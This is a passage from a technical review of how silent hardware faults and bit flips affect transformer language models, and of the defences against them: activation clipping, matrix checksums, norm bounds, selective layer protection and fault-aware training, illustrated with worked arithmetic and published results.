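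The further gain from FT2 fits the arithmetic of matrix products, since an oversized value is much easier to repair before the next product spreads it. Suppose a fault changes an up-projection output from 0.5 to 32,768, the gate value is 1 and the down-projection weights are about 0.01 in magnitude. Every coordinate of the down projection's output is then wrong by about 328. Clipping that output to ±10 leaves nearly every coordinate at a limit, so the token's update is still lost. Clipping the up projection's output to 4 leaves an error of only 3.5, which changes each coordinate by about 0.035.

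### What clipping misses

Clipping can't detect an error that stays within the normal range. *ALBERTA* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied these errors in vision transformers by flipping random bits in layer outputs and keeping only the flips that left the value within its layer's normal range. It estimated that 0.98% of such faults changed the predicted label in DeiT-base and 2.49% in the smaller DeiT-tiny. The final layer, which computes the label scores, was the most vulnerable.

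Massive activations make clipping less effective because they widen the limits. In an early block of Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, the down projection normally produces a few outputs far larger than the rest. Sun, Zhu and colleagues clip to the limit rather than to zero because setting a legitimate massive activation to zero could ruin the answer. But if the largest normal output is 2,600 and the limit is twice that, or 5,200, an ordinary coordinate that a fault raises to 655 is not clipped.

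FT2 also assumes that error-correcting memory protects the weights, so the experiments include no weight faults. A weight that is wrong from the start would distort the limits. If it added 131 to an output while the model processed the prompt, FT2 would record 131 as normal and allow values up to 262 afterwards.

The *RangeGuard* experiments apply range limits to memory faults. Ko and colleagues use the memory's usual check bits to protect a label for each value's range. The method corrects a value if an error moves it into a different range and ignores errors that leave it in the same range. With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B ran reliably up to a bit error rate of $10^{-6}$ and degraded only slightly at $10^{-5}$. Without it, some trials collapsed at a rate of $10^{-10}$.

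At a bit-flip rate of $10^{-6}$, the model's weights alone contain about 16,000 flipped bits, about 1,000 of them top exponent bits. The method deliberately leaves most of the other flips in place, and the model still works. This is strong evidence that large changes in magnitude, rather than the many small errors, cause the damage in floating-point models.

### Checking a matrix product with checksums

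A checksum can detect errors of ordinary size because it tests whether the result is correct instead of whether it looks normal. Let $A$ hold the activations, with one row per token, and let $W$ be a weight matrix. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=AW=\begin{pmatrix}2&7\\6&15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ add up to $(4, 6)$. Multiplying this row by $W$ gives $(8, 22)$, and the columns of $Y$ also add up to $(8, 22)$. The two always agree in exact arithmetic, because adding rows before the multiplication gives the same result as adding them afterwards:

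$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}(AW) = (\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)\,W$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

If a fault changes 15 to 79, the second column of $Y$ adds up to 86 instead of 22, so the error is 64. A second checksum, as in *V-ABFT* (2026), locates the error by counting the first row once and the second row twice. For the second column, this checksum should be 37 but is $7 + 2\times 79 = 165$. The difference of 128 is twice 64, so the error is in row 2, and subtracting 64 restores the 15.

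The same check misses a wrong weight. If a memory fault changes the 3 in $W$ to 67, the second column of $Y$ becomes 135 and 271, which add up to 406. The expected sum is also $4\times 1 + 6\times 67 = 406$ because it is computed from the same wrong weight. To catch this fault, the software has to sum the rows of $W$ before the fault occurs and store the result, here $(3, 3)$. Multiplying $A$ by the stored sums gives 9 and 21 as the expected row sums of $Y$, whereas the corrupted rows add up to 137 and 277.

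Stored row sums also reduce the computation needed for the check. During decode, a single request has only one row in $A$, so computing $(\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)W$ repeats the entire matrix product. With stored sums, checking one down projection in Phi-3.5-mini takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 25 million.

Liu and colleagues protected their vision transformers with checksums, which are stored sums. The checksums missed only 31 of the 3,890 flips that stayed within the normal range and changed the label, and they added less than 0.2% to the computation. Checksums can therefore catch harmful errors that clipping misses, at least in these models.

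### Rounding sets a limit on checksums

The two sums differ slightly in floating-point arithmetic even on healthy hardware, so a check needs a tolerance. The textbook formula for the tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum times the format's relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For BF16 and 4,096 terms, that product is about 32.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the tolerance instead. He collected about 80 million row discrepancies from fault-free products of random BF16 matrices and set a threshold that should raise one false alarm per million matrix products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It also caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 flips in the three lowest mantissa bits.

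The size of the tolerance explains these results. In Khosla's matrices, a typical output has a magnitude of about 21, and the tolerance corresponds to an error of about 13 in the sum of a row's 4,096 outputs. A sign flip changes an output by twice its magnitude, so the check should catch flips in outputs with magnitudes above about 6.6. About 76% of outputs are that large, which is close to the observed detection rate of 78%. A flip in the three lowest mantissa bits changes a typical output by at most about 0.7, far below the tolerance.

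The tolerance is small compared with the oversized values that ruin floating-point models, but real faults often cause smaller errors. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, in 32-bit precision, on their 15 faulty servers, and that the checksums missed the faults on 14 of them. Ma and colleagues concluded that the errors were small enough to fall within the rounding tolerance. This is consistent with the normal-looking loss during pretraining on these servers. It also means that passing a checksum does not show that a chip is healthy.

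### How much a size limit alone can catch

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a limit on output size without profiling, because the dot product of a row and a column can't exceed the product of their lengths. In the small example, the longest row of $A$ has length 5 and the longest column of $W$ has length 3.16, so no correct output can exceed 15.8, and an output of 79 must be wrong. But if a fault changes the 7 to 12, the result stays under the limit, and only the checksum reveals the error.

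Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, compared this size limit with the *V-ABFT* checksum on four dense BF16 models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They flipped the same bit position in 1, 2, 64 or 256 numbers within a small tile of a layer's output. The size limit detected 99% as many faults as the checksum, and neither method raised a false alarm. The checksum added about 6–13% to the running time, and the size limit added less than 5%.

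In these dense models, nearly every fault that the checksum detected was an oversized value. The two methods also left almost the same share of changed answers undetected, including some from low mantissa bits. Checksums appear to do worse here than in vision transformers, but the experiments differ. Altenbernd and colleagues count any change in the generated text, even if the answer is still right, while Liu and colleagues count only changed labels and compute their checksums in 64-bit precision.

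In the router of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, however, the size limit detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum. A small error in the router's scores can send a token to another expert without producing an unusual number. A protection that removes only large errors would miss this kind of fault, just as it would miss a small error that changes the order of two nearly equal logits.

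### Protecting only the sensitive products

Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the output and down projections. In Phi-3.5-mini, these account for 30.56% of the multiplications in one block's linear layers (34.6 million of 113 million per token). Across the three models, the share was 31% to 32%. The protection recovered between 80.04% of the lost accuracy (Gemma-7B on HumanEval) and 90.31% (Phi-3.5-mini on GSM8K).

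If faults strike layers in proportion to the computation each one does, the protected layers receive about 31% of the faults and account for about 85% of the damage, so a fault there does roughly 13 times as much harm as one elsewhere. But the injector chose a component at random, and Phi's implementation merges several of the projections, so up to half the faults may have hit the protected layers, which would lower the ratio to about 6. Under either estimate, the damage is concentrated in the layers where the injection campaigns had found it.

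The experiment does not show why these layers are sensitive. It protects both at once, and the same layers would be sensitive whether the cause is vector length or direct writing into the residual stream. Huang and colleagues also estimated the computational overhead from operation counts and did not measure running time.

They also tested the role of the exponent bits by running only the down projection of Phi-3.5-mini in INT8 and leaving the rest in FP16. The faults occurred in computation during the first-token step.

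| Test | Version | Without faults | With faults | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | FP16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 3.44 |
| ARC | INT8 down projection | 84.39% | 83.01% | 1.38 |
| BoolQ | FP16 | 84.00% | 79.35% | 4.65 |
| BoolQ | INT8 down projection | 82.93% | 81.74% | 1.19 |

Changing the format of one layer type removed 60% of the loss on ARC and 74% on BoolQ. This supports the idea that oversized errors in the down projection cause most of the damage at this step. The evidence would be firmer if Huang and colleagues had specified where the injector flips bits in the INT8 version, because a flip after the conversion back to FP16 could still hit an exponent bit.

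The change is not worth using as a protection on ordinary hardware. It lowers accuracy by 0.81 points on ARC and 1.07 on BoolQ when there is no fault. The gain outweighs this loss only if a fault occurs in more than about 39% of first-token steps on ARC or 31% on BoolQ.

Xie and colleagues tested the trade-off between the size and the number of errors. Their ReaLM method uses checksums to estimate both, and recomputes a matrix product only when the combination is damaging for that component. Because the matrix products use integers, the checksums match exactly on healthy hardware and need no rounding tolerance. For one component, ReaLM cut the increase in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29.

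ReaLM leaves the other errors in place, so the small remaining increase in perplexity confirms that the model tolerates them. But Xie and colleagues had fitted the thresholds to allow a perplexity increase of about 0.3, so the result of 0.29 is close to what they designed for. It shows that a rule based on the size and number of errors can separate harmful errors from harmless ones, but it is weaker evidence about why the boundary between them lies where it does.

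### Separating the current token from the stored context

An error can affect a token through the current computation or through the stored keys and values. Huang and colleagues built a check that distinguishes the two. After normal prefill, the model processes the last prompt token again with the existing KV cache and generates the first answer token a second time. If the two answer tokens differ, the system discards the run and starts again.

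This check detected 82.20% of the accuracy-reducing computation faults in prefill and the first-token step, and it increased the time to first token by 3.37%. Most of these faults therefore caused an error that a second computation did not repeat. The faults it missed mainly involved a corrupted cache, which can make both attempts produce the same wrong token. A wrong weight would also affect both attempts, so the check should miss many memory faults. The check also depends on greedy decoding.

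Altenbernd and colleagues tested the cache more directly by switching it off. The model then recomputes all keys and values at every step, so an error in them lasts for only one step. A smaller share of runs produced changed text without a detected error, which supports the idea that the cache carries errors from one token to the next.

Switching off the cache may also change where faults land. A decode step with the cache processes only the newest token, so any fault in that step hits it, whereas a step without the cache reprocesses the whole text, so a random fault will usually hit an earlier token that matters less. This difference may explain part of the fall. A cleaner test would keep the cache, corrupt the same value in both runs and restore only the stored keys and values afterwards.

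A final experiment by Huang and colleagues changed only the prompt. With faults in the first-token step, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.46% with no worked examples in the prompt to 81.76% with ten, while its fault-free accuracy stayed roughly the same. The examples may widen the gap between the right answer and the other options, making a moderate error less likely to change the model's choice, but Huang and colleagues did not measure this gap in the experiment.

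### Training models with faults

All of these methods protect models trained without faults. Such training doesn't penalize a model for relying on a few critical numbers, so its fragility may come more from training than from the transformer architecture. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) tested this in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* by training thousands of models, some with faults and some without, using 40,000 GPU-hours.

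The simulated faults imitate those of a proposed chip that runs at a voltage too low for perfect reliability. The energy needed to switch a logic gate grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% saves 36% of that energy. The chip keeps a small remainder with each number, as when checking a long multiplication by casting out nines. After every four multiplications in a dot product, it compares the remainders with the running sum. If they disagree, it discards those four products and continues from the previous sum.

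The simulation therefore divides each dot product into blocks of four elements and sets each block to zero with probability $p$, which ranges from 0 to 0.2. It applies these faults to the query, key, value, output, gate, up and down projections, and to the two attention products (queries with keys, and attention weights with values). It does not apply them to embeddings, normalisation, nonlinear functions, residual additions or the output head. Each sequence gets new random faults in each forward pass, but all its tokens get the same faults, so within a pass they resemble weight faults.

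These faults never create an oversized value, but they are dense. By the same reasoning as for flipped binary weights, dropping a fraction $p$ of the terms in a dot product causes a relative error of about $\sqrt{p}$, or 10% at $p = 0.01$ and 45% at $p = 0.2$. This error appears in every output of every affected product, so the experiment is closer to analog noise than to a single bit flip.

McCourt and colleagues trained Llama-style models in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on up to 35 billion tokens of web text. They compared the models' loss on unseen text.

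### Collapse of models trained without faults

Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when faults appeared only at inference. McCourt and colleagues also trained a 50-million-parameter model on eight amounts of data, spanning a factor of 100, with eight random starts for each amount. More training data normally lowers the loss, but it helped less under faults, and above a certain fault rate it made the models worse.

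They divided the damage into two parts. The first is a higher output temperature. The model gives token $k$, whose logit is $a_k$, a probability proportional to $e^{a_k/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88% at $\tau = 1$ and 73% at $\tau = 2$. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and dividing the faulty logits by the right constant would restore the original probabilities.

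The second part is scrambling, in which the logits change relative to one another and no rescaling can restore them. Let $P$ be the distribution over next tokens without faults, $Q$ the distribution with faults and $P^*$ the version of $P$ at another temperature that comes closest to $Q$. The total divergence then splits exactly:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = D(Q\,\|\,P^*) + D(P^*\,\|\,P)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the scrambling and the second is the change in temperature. The split is exact for the sum over all the contexts tested.

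Both parts grew rapidly in models trained without faults and were worse after more training. Models trained with faults kept a constant temperature and lost almost no capacity until the fault rate at inference exceeded the rate in training.

The temperature result doesn't show that each faulty run becomes less certain. For each of 256 contexts, McCourt and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities over 1,000 random sets of faults before fitting the temperature. Even if each set made the model confident in a different wrong word, the average would be spread over many words and would fit a high temperature.

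McCourt and colleagues connect the collapse to super weights, which dropping a block can remove. They also cite evidence that models develop more oversized features as training continues, which would explain why more training hurts.

Their experiment does not isolate this cause, though. Yu and colleagues found that removing Llama-7B's super weight raised its loss by about 5.4. At $p = 0.01$, the faults would drop that weight in 1% of passes, adding only about 0.05 to the average loss. The other 99% of passes would still have a 10% error in every affected product, which may do more harm. Protecting the super weights while dropping ordinary ones would separate the two effects.

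### Fault tolerance and model size

To measure how much larger a model must be to tolerate faults, McCourt and colleagues compare each model trained with faults to an ordinary one on reliable hardware. If a model with $N$ weights and fault rate $p$ reaches the same loss as an ordinary model with $\eta$ weights, its relative capacity is $\eta/N$. A relative capacity of 0.7 means that an ordinary model with 30% fewer weights would reach the same loss.

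Ordinary models follow a scaling law in which part of the loss falls as a power of model size. Models trained with faults needed an additional term:

$$L = E + e^{\alpha_0 - \alpha_1 n - \alpha_2 n^2} + L_D, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $E$ is the lowest loss that any model can reach, $L_D$ is the part that shrinks with more training data, and $N_0$ is a reference size of 40 million weights. The new coefficient $\alpha_2$ is zero without faults and grows with the fault rate. The usual law, which lacks this coefficient, fit poorly to the models trained with faults.

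With unlimited data, $L_D$ vanishes. If $E$ is also the same with and without faults, setting the two losses equal and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2,$$

where

$$c_0 = \frac{\alpha_0(p)-\alpha_0(0)}{\alpha_1(0)},\quad c_1 = 1-\frac{\alpha_1(p)}{\alpha_1(0)},\quad c_2 = \frac{\alpha_2(p)}{\alpha_1(0)}.$$

This is a parabola, so capacity first falls with model size and then recovers. With invented values of $c_0 = 0.3$, $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.05$, capacity is 74% at 40 million weights, falls to a minimum of 70% at about 110 million and rises to 86% at 800 million.

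Simple repetition would not produce this recovery. If a model protected itself by storing more copies of each value as it grew, the useful fraction of its weights would shrink. The best error-correcting codes need only a fixed fraction of extra symbols, however long the message. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that models trained with faults learn something similar, so that below some threshold fault rate, capacity stays above a positive constant as models grow without limit.

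### Limits of the conjecture

The largest model had about $10^9$ weights, while commercial models have $10^{11}$ or more. The fitted parabola cannot hold at that size. With the invented coefficients above, it would give a capacity of about 720% at $10^{11}$ weights, so a model on faulty hardware would match a reliable one seven times its size. The curve must flatten, but the data do not show at what level.

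The outcome depends on whether faults raise the lowest reachable loss $E$. If $E$ is 1.55 without faults and 1.65 with them, a fault-free model of some finite size reaches 1.65, but no model with faults can go lower, however large it is. Then $\eta$ stops growing as $N$ increases, and capacity falls towards zero. McCourt and colleagues fixed $E$ at 1.55 for all fault rates because their models' losses were too far above $E$ to measure it. They estimate that an experiment to settle the question would take about $10^8$ GPU-hours.

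The recovery also relies on a correction for limited training data. The models above 110 million weights were trained on at most 20 tokens per weight, compared with up to 320 for the smaller ones, and the fitted law was then used to subtract the benefit they would have gained from more data. Models trained with faults need more data to reach the same result, and the extra data needed grows with the fault rate, so the correction is largest at high fault rates, where it matters most. The upturn is visible in the corrected data without the parabola, but it still depends on the correction.

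The fault model is also mild because the simulated chip detects every error and turns it into a zero, whereas real remainder checks miss any error that is a multiple of the divisor. An undetected flip of a top exponent bit could still put $10^{38}$ into the residual stream, and these experiments don't test whether training can prepare a model for that. They also inject no faults into normalisation or the output head, where other experiments found high sensitivity.

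The results support the view that fragility depends on training. Models with the same architecture reacted very differently to the same faults, depending on whether they had been trained with them. McCourt and colleagues did not examine the models' weights or activations, so it is still unclear how this training reduces fragility. If super weights and massive activations are the cause of fragility, they should be rarer or less critical in the models trained with faults. The weights of all the models are available, so other researchers can check.
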